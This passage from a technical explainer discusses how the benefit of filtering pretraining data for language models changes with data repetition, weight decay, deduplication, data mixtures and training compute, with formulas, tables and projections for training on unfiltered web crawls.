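An average over training budgets can be misleading, whether it is an arithmetic or a geometric mean. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* measured how much models gain on MMLU when they can look up passages from pretraining datasets. Across five model sizes, the compute multiplier had an arithmetic mean of 4.86 and a geometric mean of 4.66, but it was only 2.88 at the largest size. For a developer planning a large run, the figure from the largest budget tested is a better guide than either average.

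An average also overweights similar benchmarks unless they are grouped first. Four of BETR's ten core benchmarks consist of science or exam questions, and their scores tend to rise together. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, the DCLM-Baseline classifier has a geometric mean multiplier of 6.3 for those four benchmarks and 1.4 for the other six.

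## What a strict filter costs when text has to be repeated

Published multipliers, such as 2.6 for the DCLM-Baseline classifier, come from training runs that had enough selected text to avoid repeating any of it. A run is data-limited if it needs more tokens than its dataset has, so it has to make more than one pass, or epoch, over the data. A stricter filter selects better text but leaves less of it, so a run of a given length needs more epochs, and the model learns less from a page with each repetition. The faster the value of repeated text falls, the less of the published multiplier remains.

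### The 2023 repetition law

The standard formula comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters on parts of C4, for up to 1,500 epochs. They assumed that each pass over a text teaches the model a fixed share less than the pass before. Adding up the passes and simplifying gives

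effective tokens = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and R* is a constant. The effective number replaces D in the loss formula. A fit to 182 of the runs gave R* = 15.4, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before.

With this constant, four epochs are equivalent to 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and 16 epochs are equivalent to 10.6. The total can't exceed 16.4, however many times the text is repeated. In one test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion tokens. Results like this are the basis for the common advice that repeating text for up to four epochs does almost no harm.

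The formula's main weakness is that the predicted benefit of repetition can level off but never become negative. In practice, too many epochs can make a model worse. In some runs, including those with 44 epochs, the loss rose midway through training. Muennighoff and colleagues excluded the runs they could identify as harmed by too many epochs or parameters, so their constant may overstate the benefit of heavy repetition.

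They also tested filtering and repetition together on models with 4.2 billion parameters, each trained on 84 billion tokens. From a collection of 178 billion tokens, one filter kept the quarter that a language model trained on Wikipedia predicted best. Training on this quarter for about two epochs improved the average score on 19 tasks. Another filter removed documents with overlapping passages, which left only 21 billion tokens, and training on these for four epochs did not improve the score. The collection was already fairly clean, and filtering helped more on a noisier one.

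### A strict and a loose dataset at three budgets

Suppose a developer must choose between a strictly filtered dataset and a loosely filtered one. The strict one has 3.8 trillion tokens, the published size of DCLM-Baseline. The loose one has 24 trillion, like the cleaned pool DCLM-RefinedWeb, and each of its tokens counts as 1/2.6, or about 0.38, of a strict token. The table applies the repetition law with R* = 15.4 to both and gives the results in strict tokens.

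| Training tokens (trillions) | Epochs, strict | Effective tokens, strict (trillions) | Epochs, loose | Effective tokens, loose (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.9 | 14 | 0.6 | 5.8 |
| 60 | 15.8 | 40 | 2.5 | 22 |
| 240 | 63 | 61 | 10 | 72 |

The strict dataset is clearly better at 15 trillion training tokens and still better at 60 trillion, even after almost 16 epochs. At 240 trillion it is worse, because it has nearly reached its maximum of 62 trillion effective tokens, while the loose dataset's maximum is about 151 trillion. The two are equal at about 185 trillion training tokens. A compute-optimal run of that length would take about 10^28 FLOP, roughly 20 times the figure Mohri and colleagues give for frontier models. Overtrained models reach the same number of tokens with less compute.

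This result assumes that the value of 0.38, which comes from benchmark accuracy in runs of at most 152 billion tokens, holds for runs over a thousand times longer. The value also comes from a selection of 10% of the pool, or 2.4 trillion tokens, so a selection of 3.8 trillion would probably have a somewhat lower average value. The calculation uses the same R* for both datasets, ignores any effect of model size, and rules out mixing the two datasets.

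The most doubtful assumption is that every token in each dataset is distinct. DCLM-Baseline has only about 1.0 trillion distinct tokens, and the web text in Nemotron-CC, a rough stand-in for the loose dataset, has about 4.4 trillion. If we use these sizes and keep the value of 0.38, the datasets are equal at about 60 trillion training tokens. Counting duplicates as distinct text therefore makes a strict filter look useful for runs about three times as long.

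### Ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline

In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared up to ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered dataset, with one epoch of DCLM-RefinedWeb, the pool it was filtered from. They kept the model and the total number of training tokens the same. Ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline produced the better model at several compute budgets, provided that they increased the weight decay.

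Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters slightly towards zero at every training step, which makes it harder for the model to memorise particular documents. The table shows the average score on 22 tasks for models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline. Because this total is fixed, more epochs mean fewer distinct tokens.

| Epochs | Default weight decay | Twice the default | Three times the default |
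|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

At the default weight decay, training for ten epochs gave a result 0.061 worse than training on fresh text. Doubling the weight decay closed more than half of this gap, but it slightly hurt the model trained on each text only once. A study that uses the same weight decay for all its runs will therefore overstate the harm from repetition.

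The 2023 law predicts that the strict dataset would outperform the loose one even without a change in weight decay. By its formula, ten epochs of the strict tenth are worth 7.8 epochs of fresh strict text. That is about twice the value of the loose dataset, which is ten times as large but worth only 10/2.6, or 3.8.

Better datasets did not tolerate more repetition than worse ones, which supports using a single R* for both datasets in the worked example. But tokens per parameter mattered a great deal, and models trained on more tokens per parameter could repeat DCLM-Baseline more times before the loose dataset matched it. Fang and colleagues also warn that when data are much scarcer than compute, a few epochs of the loose dataset will probably beat very many epochs of the strict one.

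### Repeating the best documents more often

A developer can also repeat some documents more often than others. This already happens by accident in DCLM-Baseline, which still contains many duplicates. Fang and colleagues found that 33% of its documents were near-copies when they built it from one of the smaller DataComp-LM pools, and 83% when they used 20 times as many crawl files. Enlarging a filtered dataset by using more crawl files therefore partly repeats the same text.

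They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens chosen from DCLM-Baseline in different ways. They ranked each document by the quality classifier's score and by its number of copies, then used the worse of the two ranks.

| Selection from DCLM-Baseline | Average of 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups of duplicates, with all their copies | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Random documents after removing all duplicates | 41.7 | 28.5 |
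| Random documents | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| One copy of each document that had at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Top-ranked documents, four copies each | 44.6 | 38.5 |
| Up to four copies, with more for higher ranks | 46.0 | 44.2 |
| Top-ranked documents, one copy each | 46.1 | 46.0 |

Keeping whole groups of duplicates gave by far the worst result, so the repeats themselves were harmful. But frequently copied documents tended to be better. Choosing documents at random before deduplication favours them, because each copy is another chance of selection, and this worked better than choosing at random from the deduplicated dataset. The number of copies is therefore a useful signal of quality, even if the model should be trained on only one of them.

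There was no reason to repeat text with trillions of tokens to choose from. Fang and colleagues also simulated a shortage by first cutting the dataset to 280 billion tokens, including its usual share of duplicates. Giving higher-scoring documents more copies, up to five, then did best at 41.2, compared with 40.4 for using as many different documents as possible. This small lead suggests that repeating better documents more often becomes useful when good text runs short.

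### Penalties for repetition

A formula that allows for harm changes the outlook for strict filters. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens as fresh ones and then add a separate penalty for overfitting, which means learning the details of the training text at the expense of new text:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + R))^b + P·R·N/U

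The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per distinct token. The formula was fitted to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens. With one extra constant, P, it explained 95% of the variation in loss among runs with repetition, compared with 58% for the 2023 formula. A version with four extra constants explained over 99%, and in that version the penalty grew faster than linearly with the number of repeats.

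They also re-estimated R* for the older formula and got 7.8 with ordinary weight decay and 14.0 with ten times as much. On Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs, they got between 24 and 39, depending on the version of the formula, which is higher than the original figure. R* therefore depends on the training recipe and on how researchers fit the formula. It depended less on filtering, since it was 7.5 for FineWeb-Edu and 7.8 for ordinary FineWeb. With R* = 7.8, the published datasets in the worked example are equal at about 95 trillion training tokens instead of 185 trillion.

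The new formula also reverses earlier advice on how to spend compute when data are scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended increasing epochs faster than parameters. Lovelace and colleagues traced this advice to loss constants taken from another group's experiments. When they estimated the constants from the 2023 runs instead, the recommendation changed to larger models and fewer epochs. They then used each formula to choose a model for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, and trained both. The model chosen with the 2023 formula had 950 million parameters, trained for seven epochs, and reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 19.3. The model chosen with the new formula had 2.2 billion parameters, trained for three epochs, and reached 17.7.

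The penalty formula fits the result with 12.6-billion-parameter models quite well. With ordinary weight decay, ten epochs on 25.2 billion distinct tokens would add about 0.10 to the loss, while text worth 2.6 times as much would lower it by only about 0.03. Strong weight decay reduced P by about 70%, which would lower the penalty to about 0.03 and make the two datasets roughly equal. The strict dataset scored higher on benchmarks after weight decay was increased, so the formula may be slightly too pessimistic here.

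At larger scales, the formula predicts much worse results for strict filters. In the worked example, the strict dataset would be better for a compute-optimal run of 15 trillion tokens only with strong weight decay. At 60 trillion tokens, the penalty would be between 0.08 and 0.27, while the advantage of better text would be only about 0.003. But such a run would use a model with 3 trillion parameters, about 3,000 times larger than any in the fit, so these figures mainly show how much the predictions depend on the choice of formula.

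Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found a very similar pattern in models with 23 million to 361 million parameters. Repeating text instead of using fresh text added a loss nearly proportional to R·N/U, the quantity in the penalty above. In about a quarter of the cases they could check, a model that repeated its text ended with a higher loss than one that stopped after one epoch. The 2023 formula cannot represent this result.

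To measure the value of repeated text, they worked out how many fresh tokens would have given the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. They then looked for the number of epochs at which repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones on average, and found that it was about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where D counts all training tokens, including repeats. This gives 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. The 2023 law with R* = 15.4 puts the same point at about 25 epochs. The two studies used different training recipes, and Chai and Xiong did not test large models, but the gap suggests that the older law overstates the value of later epochs.

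Their results also explain why studies disagree about large models. With a fixed amount of distinct text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed. A developer who moves to a larger model without loosening the filter is in the first situation, because the amount of distinct text stays fixed. Repeating one part of the dataset several times before moving on to the next was much worse than spreading the repeats out.

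### Mixing strict and loose text

A developer does not have to choose a single cutoff. Liu and colleagues extended their model of six quality bands to include repetition. They treat training as the accumulation of information, which they add up over the bands:

information = Σ f·M·log K·(1 − e^(−λr/log K))

For each band, f is the value of a token, M is the number of distinct tokens used, and r is the number of times the model trains on them. K is the total number of training tokens. The constant λ is larger for larger models, so they learn what they can from a text in fewer passes. The predicted loss is proportional to information^(−0.044). The loss is calculated from accuracy on five benchmarks. Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On mixtures and models not used in the fit, with up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens, its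 average error was 0.15%.

They then searched for the best mixture at different budgets. The table shows their predictions for a 7-billion-parameter model that draws on a source of 500 billion tokens. The figures in brackets, calculated from the band sizes, show how many times the model trains on each band.

| Training tokens (billions) | Share from the top 5% | Share from the next 15% | Share from the next 20% |
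|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 55% (6.6 times) | 44% (1.8 times) | under 1% |
| 500 | 50% (9.9 times) | 49% (3.3 times) | 1% |
| 800 | 44% (14 times) | 43% (4.6 times) | 13% (once) |
| 1,000 | 40% (16 times) | 39% (5.2 times) | 21% (2.1 times) |

As the run gets longer, the best mixture includes worse text, but the best text still gets the most repeats. The filter should stay stricter for smaller models. For a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, the formula's mixture still draws about 99% of its text from the top two bands. Most of these mixtures are untested predictions, but in one check with a 2.5-billion-parameter model, the formula's mixture did better than the standard ones.

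Sedova and colleagues studied the simpler case of one scarce dataset and an endless supply of ordinary text. If a share h of D training tokens comes from the scarce set, which has U distinct tokens and is read r times, then

effective tokens = (1 − h)D + τU(1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

Here τ is the value of a scarce token relative to an ordinary one, and r₁ plays the role of R*. The loss formula then becomes

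L = E + G/N^a + B·N^c/(effective tokens)^b + g·h

The factor N^c makes a shortage of text more harmful to larger models, and the last term adds a small penalty for devoting more of the training to the scarce set. The evidence comes from more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters.

In these mixtures, the best number of passes over the scarce text was often between 15 and 20, far above the usual advice of four. The ordinary text keeps adding new material, which seems to slow overfitting. But Sedova and colleagues measured loss on text similar to the scarce set, and in the experiments on quality they tested on the data used to train the quality classifier. A broader test would probably favour fewer repeats. The formula is only a rough guide, because its recommended mixtures wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens compared with the best mixture in the experiments.

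### Training methods that need less text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how much a model can learn from a fixed dataset if compute is free. They started with 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, extra epochs and parameters eventually made the models worse, and the best loss was about 3.75. When they tuned the weight decay for each model size, the best value for the larger models was about 30 times higher. The loss then kept falling as the models grew, following

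L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. An infinitely large model would therefore reach 3.43. By their estimate, the ordinary recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to match this.

Ensembles did even better. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text. The estimated loss with an unlimited number of models of unlimited size was 3.17, which the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match. The best ensemble actually trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and was equivalent to using 3.75 times as much text. A single model with 300 million parameters could gain most of the benefit of an eight-model ensemble by training on text that the ensemble generated.

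These methods could make strict filters useful in longer runs. If a gain of 3.75 held at much larger scales, a dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens could be as useful as one of about 14 trillion. The experiments went up to only 1.6 billion tokens, although the gain showed no sign of shrinking over that range. The methods also save text rather than compute. Training five large models for many epochs takes a lot of compute, so a recipe that needs a quarter of the text can still have a compute multiplier below 1. The same methods would also help with a loosely filtered dataset, once a run was long enough to repeat it.

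### Converting a multiplier for a data-limited run

To adjust a multiplier m measured with an endless supply of text, a developer can take these steps:

1. Count the distinct tokens in the filtered dataset and in the pool.
2. Use a repetition law to calculate the effective tokens in the planned run on filtered text.
3. Multiply the result by m. This is the number of effective tokens that a run on the pool would need.
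4. Find how many training tokens from the pool would provide that many effective tokens, allowing for any repetition of the pool.
5. Divide this number by the number of training tokens in the filtered run.

The answer is the multiplier for two models of the same size. If the pool is large enough to avoid repetition, the steps reduce to

multiplier = m × effective tokens/training tokens

where both token counts are for the filtered run. For ten epochs with R* = 15.4, the ratio is 0.78, so a multiplier of 2.6 falls to about 2.0. The table applies the full method to the worked example. The first two columns of results use the published sizes of 3.8 and 24 trillion tokens, and the last uses 1.0 and 4.4 trillion tokens of distinct text.

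| Tokens in the filtered run (trillions) | Published sizes, R* = 15.4 | Published sizes, R* = 7.8 | Distinct text, R* = 15.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 60 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 240 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The lower rows are much less certain than the top one, because they involve far more epochs and the formula leaves out any harm from repetition. A simple safeguard is to stop relying on the formula at the point where Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens had lost half their value. At 20 tokens per parameter, that point is 5.5 epochs, which allows a run of about 21 trillion tokens on DCLM-Baseline at its published size, but only about 5.5 trillion if we count only its distinct text. For longer runs, a developer should loosen the filter or mix in other text.

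## How the gain changes as training compute grows

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) argued that developers cannot choose a filter without knowing how much compute they will use for training. The evidence came from CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, trained on data from a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs from Common Crawl. A popular filter designed for the LAION dataset keeps only pairs that an existing CLIP model rates as similar enough. It kept about 10% of this pool.

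After training on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, average accuracy over 18 tasks was 7.5 percentage points higher with the filtered data than with the unfiltered pool. After about 450 million pairs, the unfiltered pool gave higher accuracy. By then, each filtered pair had been used about 35 times, compared with 3.5 times for each pair in the unfiltered pool.

Goyal and colleagues explained the reversal with a formula for the error after n training examples:

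error = a·n^b + d

The exponent b is negative, and more useful examples have a more negative b. With each repeat, b shrinks towards zero by a constant factor. A second filter, T-MARS, which ignores writing inside the image, ranked the pairs. For the best 10% of pairs, b started at −0.18 and halved after about 4.4 repeats. For pairs ranked between 30% and 40%, it started at −0.10. On their fifth pass, the best 10% therefore had a b of about −0.095 and were slightly less useful than fresh pairs from the 30–40% group. The best share to keep was 10% for runs of up to 100 million pairs, 20% up to 350 million, and 30% beyond that.

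These numbers do not carry over directly to language models. CLIP training compares each image-text pair with the others, so a pool ten times larger offers a hundred times as many comparisons. Goyal and colleagues warn that the reversal might come much later in a larger pool. Their explanation also depends entirely on repetition, so it leaves open whether a bigger model would do better with a looser filter even if the good text never ran out.

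### The best share of text to keep

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* tested this with BETR, the filter that ranks pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. The researchers trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC and compared them as if each selection were endless. The top 3% gave the highest accuracy below about 10^21 FLOP, the top 10% around 10^22, and the top 30% beyond 10^23. Larger compute-optimal runs thus favoured looser filters without any repetition. The researchers summarised the trend with the formula

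F = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

where F is the best share to keep, in percent, and C is the training compute in FLOP. The trend was weaker for the other pool, DCLM-RefinedWeb:

F = 6 × 10^−3 × C^0.14

| Training compute (FLOP) | Best share of Nemotron-CC | Best share of DCLM-RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4% | 4% |
| 10^22 | 13% | 7% |
| 10^23 | 22% | 10% |
| 10^25 | 71% | 19% |
| 10^27 | all of it | 36% |

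Setting F to 100 and solving for C gives the budget at which filtering would stop being useful, about 4 × 10^25 FLOP for Nemotron-CC and about 10^30 for DCLM-RefinedWeb. These extrapolations do not appear in the paper. The largest run behind the formulas used about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so the first budget is more than 6,000 times larger and the second more than 100 million times larger. The researchers chose this type of formula for its simplicity, and they note that an S-shaped curve might fit better as the share approaches 100%. The two estimates also differ by a factor of tens of thousands, even though the pools came from the same crawl and were tested with the same filter and benchmarks. The budget at which filtering would stop being useful is therefore almost unknown, although both pools show the same direction of change.

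Nemotron-CC has fewer near-copies than DCLM-RefinedWeb, and almost a third of it is rewritten text. Its lower-ranked documents are therefore probably more useful, which may explain the difference between the pools.

Model size seems to matter more than the length of training. For a model with a fixed size of 6.6 billion parameters, the best share of Nemotron-CC rose more slowly:

F = 0.26 × D^0.13

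where D is the number of training tokens. If such a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would use about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and the best share would be about 13%. A compute-optimal run with the same compute would have a much larger model, and its best share would be about 35%. Developers of small, overtrained models should therefore filter more strictly than their compute budget alone would suggest, as long as they have enough text.

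At 20 tokens per parameter, the share of text kept under the formula is too small for training budgets above about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for Nemotron-CC and 5 × 10^24 FLOP for DCLM-RefinedWeb, so developers have to repeat text. This repetition is another reason to loosen the filter, and the formulas don't account for it.

### Whether the saving shrinks

A filter's advantage can shrink long before the filter becomes useless. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports scores for 7-billion-parameter models after 140 billion and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The table shows how many percentage points each 10% selection gains over its unfiltered pool in average accuracy on the ten core benchmarks.

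| Pool and selection | Lead at 140 billion tokens | Lead at 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline classifier | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb, BETR aimed at 39 other benchmarks | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb, BETR aimed at these ten | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Nemotron-CC, DCLM-Baseline classifier | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, BETR aimed at 39 other benchmarks | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Nemotron-CC, BETR aimed at these ten | 5.1 | 2.6 |

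Every lead fell by about half or more. Some of the fall on DCLM-RefinedWeb comes from MMLU, because the unfiltered model still scored near chance on it in the shorter run. Without MMLU, the classifier's lead on that pool fell from 2.7 points to 0.8.

Scores rise more slowly in longer runs, so a lead in points can shrink even if the compute multiplier does not. Comparing the fitted loss curves at several compute budgets is a better test of whether the multiplier fell. The paper lists the curves' constants for some benchmarks. The table below gives multipliers calculated from those constants, for training on BETR's top 30% of Nemotron-CC instead of the whole pool. The calculation assumes 11 tokens per parameter, which is close to the paper's optimum, and uses loss on the correct answers.

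| Compute spent on filtered text (FLOP) | Multiplier on ARC-Easy | Multiplier on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 10^21 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 10^22 | 1.6 | 4.7 |

As compute grows, the saving shrinks on one benchmark and grows on the other. The constants have wide confidence intervals, so neither trend is certain, and the last row extrapolates beyond the largest runs. Still, the table shows why a single average multiplier is a poor way to predict the gain at a much larger budget.

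### Training on the raw crawl

Mohri and colleagues asked whether a large enough training run needs any filter. They could not train on the whole crawl, so they took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM-Pool. They trained models with 15 million, 80 million, 330 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on these samples, often for many epochs, and tuned the weight decay for each model.

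The main measure was the average loss on the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu, and Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by language models. All three are much cleaner than the crawl, so the unfiltered sample did not especially resemble the test text, which makes its success more convincing.

In models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered 670-million-token sample eventually overtook all five filtered versions, and it did so sooner in larger models. At 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample seemed unlikely to overtake any filtered version except DCLM-Baseline. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered sample reached the lowest loss, 3.37.

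Measured by the lowest loss at each compute budget, the unfiltered sample went from the worst dataset to the best as the budget grew. At every budget, at least two other datasets did better than the one filtered with the repetition rule.

The DCLM-Baseline pipeline was at an unfair disadvantage in this comparison because it keeps only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, fewer than the smallest model has parameters. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, slightly more than the RefinedWeb rules had kept. The unfiltered sample still gave a lower loss with a large enough model and enough training, so a severe shortage of text in the strictest dataset does not explain the whole result.

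### Why large models tolerate junk

The researchers also added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token sample. One was random strings made from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters. The other was more documents from the crawl with their words shuffled. The largest addition of shuffled text was eight times the size of the original sample.

Adding either shuffled text or random strings hurt the 15-million-parameter model. At 330 million parameters, after about 11 billion training tokens, models trained with added shuffled text had a lower loss than the model trained on the original sample, except at the largest addition. A shuffled document still shows which words occur together, so a model can learn that "France" and "Paris" are related if they appear in the same jumbled sentence. Random strings contain no such information, but the increase in loss they caused also shrank as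 the models grew.

The advantage of the shuffled text disappeared on the first token of a document, where the model has no earlier words to show whether the document is shuffled, so its prediction has to allow for both kinds of text. This suggests that large models handle junk by recognising it from context and treating it separately.

Mohri and colleagues describe this idea with a simple mathematical model. In place of a language model, they use a linear map of rank r, which can represent at most r independent patterns linking inputs to outputs. The data consist of several tasks with one pattern each. The inputs of different tasks have no directions in common, so the map can separate them exactly. With unlimited data, the lowest possible error is

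noise + σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + σ²_ρ

Here ρ is the number of independent patterns in the combined data, and σ₁ to σ_ρ measure their strength, from strongest to weakest. A pattern is stronger if its task is common or it has a large effect on the output. The best map of rank r represents only the r strongest patterns.

Suppose that three useful patterns have squared strengths of 5, 3 and 1, and a junk pattern has a squared strength of 4. If the patterns are unrelated to each other, a map of rank 3 will represent the ones with squared strengths of 5, 4 and 3. The junk displaces the weakest useful pattern, which adds 1 to the error. A map of rank 4 can represent all four patterns, so the junk adds no error. Similarly, junk may take up capacity that a small language model needs for useful patterns, while a large model has room for both.

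The proof covers only the lowest error possible with unlimited data, so it does not show how much extra training the junk would require. It also assumes that useful and useless inputs are easy to tell apart, which is less likely for a page that looks reliable but is wrong. Because junk is at best harmless in this model, the theory cannot explain why the unfiltered crawl did better than filtered text. That advantage must come from useful information in the discarded pages, which matters when good text is limited.

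### Projecting the result to the whole crawl

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny compared with the 240 trillion tokens in DCLM-Pool. To see how the result changes with sample size, Mohri and colleagues compared larger unfiltered samples with the same samples filtered by the RefinedWeb rules. For each model size, they found the shortest run on unfiltered text that gave a lower loss than the best RefinedWeb run of any length.

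The 1-billion-parameter model overtook RefinedWeb after about one epoch on the 670-million-token sample, three epochs on a 2-billion-token sample and ten epochs on a 10-billion-token sample. The required training therefore rose about 150-fold, from about 0.7 billion tokens to 100 billion, while the sample grew only 15-fold. Larger models needed fewer epochs. The 80-million-parameter model overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest sample but seemed unable to do so on the largest. The loss can start to rise after a hundred or more epochs, so a model that is too small for its sample may never overtake RefinedWeb.

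The researchers then fitted two trends of compute against pool size. One assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio of a recent Chinese model, DeepSeek V4. The other assumed four epochs. Both put the crossing for the full 240 trillion tokens near 10^30 FLOP. They imply very different training runs, however, as a calculation with C = 6ND shows:

| Assumption | Parameters | Training tokens | Passes over the full pool |
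|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens per parameter | 17 trillion | 10,000 trillion | 42 |
| Four epochs | 170 trillion | 960 trillion | 4 |

Both trends use the same crossing points, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Some of those points were extrapolated from runs that stopped before the crossing. Each trend fits a straight line on logarithmic axes with an R² above 0.99, but the largest sample is only 15 times the size of the smallest. The projection extends the line to a pool 24,000 times larger than the largest sample.

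The estimate of 10^30 FLOP for the full pool depends heavily on how fast the compute needed to reach the crossing grows with pool size. The crossing for 1 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, so reaching 10^30 requires compute to grow with roughly the square of the pool size. An error of 0.1 in that exponent would change the estimate by a factor of about 2.7, and an error of 0.5 would change it by a factor of about 150.

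### What could move the crossing point

Duplicates are common in the full crawl but rare in the small samples. Mohri and colleagues do not expect this to change their general conclusion, but it could change the numbers a lot. Removing exact copies left about 22% of the documents behind CuraWeb. If it left the same share of DCLM-Pool's tokens, and the copies only made the pool effectively smaller, the square relationship would put the crossing near 5 × 10^28 FLOP. But Chudnovsky and colleagues showed in experiments that heavily repeated text can also damage a model. In that case the crossing would come later, or not at all, unless developers removed the copies first.

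The gain from filtering also depends on the measure. Nait Saada and colleagues found a mismatch between benchmark scores and loss, so unfiltered text could give a lower loss while a filtered dataset still gave better scores on exams and science questions. Mohri and colleagues also tested their models on PIQA, ARC-Easy and Social IQA, a benchmark about everyday social situations, and found roughly the same trends, with much more noise. Small models can answer some of these easy questions, so the tests provide little evidence about mathematics, code or expert knowledge.

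The experiments used only dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many large models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, which processes each token with only some of the parameters. Such models can be less stable in training, so they may need cleaner text. They also make model sizes harder to compare, because the total number of parameters can be much larger than the number used for each token.

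Each run used a single dataset from beginning to end. Developers can change the mixture partway through, as Li and colleagues did when they raised the share of mathematics in the final phase. A developer could train a model on most of the crawl first and finish with the best documents, which might combine the broad knowledge in the whole pool with the benefits of a strict filter. If that works, the best way to use a very large amount of compute would still involve ranking pages by quality, even if developers discarded none of them.

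The projection compares the raw crawl only with RefinedWeb. Skipping filtering would make sense only if the raw crawl also beat every other selection, including looser ones. An English classifier, for example, keeps more than twice as much text as the full RefinedWeb rules. The raw crawl might overtake RefinedWeb at 10^30 FLOP and still do worse than text filtered only to remove random characters and exact copies.

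### Today's training runs

Every filter still beat the whole pool in the 7-billion-parameter runs, which used 1.4 trillion tokens and about 6 × 10^22 FLOP each. The filtered runs did so despite repeating their data, since the top 10% of Nemotron-CC contains only 630 billion tokens and each run needed more than two passes over it. Fang and colleagues also found that ten epochs of a strictly filtered dataset could beat one epoch of the larger pool it came from. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important whenever compute is the bottleneck.

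Frontier runs are thousands of times larger. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026) that uses figures from the New York Times, gives a higher total of nearly 10^27 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These totals may include training after pretraining.

At 10^27 FLOP, the formula for Nemotron-CC implies that a developer should keep the whole pool, while the formula for DCLM-RefinedWeb implies keeping about a third. No published experiment in this range shows which formula is more accurate. Both formulas apply to text that has already passed basic cleaning, so neither implies that a developer should train on the raw crawl.

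A 10^30 FLOP training run would use about a thousand times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take between four and five years. Mohri and colleagues cite a broadly consistent forecast of 10^29 FLOP by 2030. If their own projection for the raw crawl is right, it could become competitive early in the next decade, but their uncertainty about the crossing point is equivalent to more than several years of compute growth.

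The BETR formula's figure of 10^30 does not confirm this projection, because the two describe different choices. The BETR formula for DCLM-RefinedWeb estimates when a developer should stop selecting the best pages from a crawl already filtered by the RefinedWeb rules, whereas the projection by Mohri and colleagues estimates when a developer should stop applying those rules. The text that counts as unfiltered in the BETR calculation is therefore the filtered dataset in the projection.

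The calculations also treat the supply of text differently. BETR's formula assumes that no selection ever runs out of new text. That assumption would fail badly in a compute-optimal run of 10^30 FLOP, which would need about 1,800 trillion tokens, or some 76 passes over DCLM-RefinedWeb. The other projection depends on repetition, because the repeated filtered text stops improving the model while the larger crawl still helps. BETR also measures accuracy on benchmarks that its filter targets, whereas the other study measures loss on general English text.

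The matching numbers are probably a coincidence. With the same best share at 10^22 FLOP, filtering would stop being useful at about 3 × 10^31 FLOP if the exponent in the BETR formula were 0.12 instead of 0.14, and at about 10^29 FLOP if it were 0.16. For Nemotron-CC, where the measured exponent was 0.25, the same method puts that point at a budget the largest training runs have already passed.

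## Separating the gain from reweighting domains

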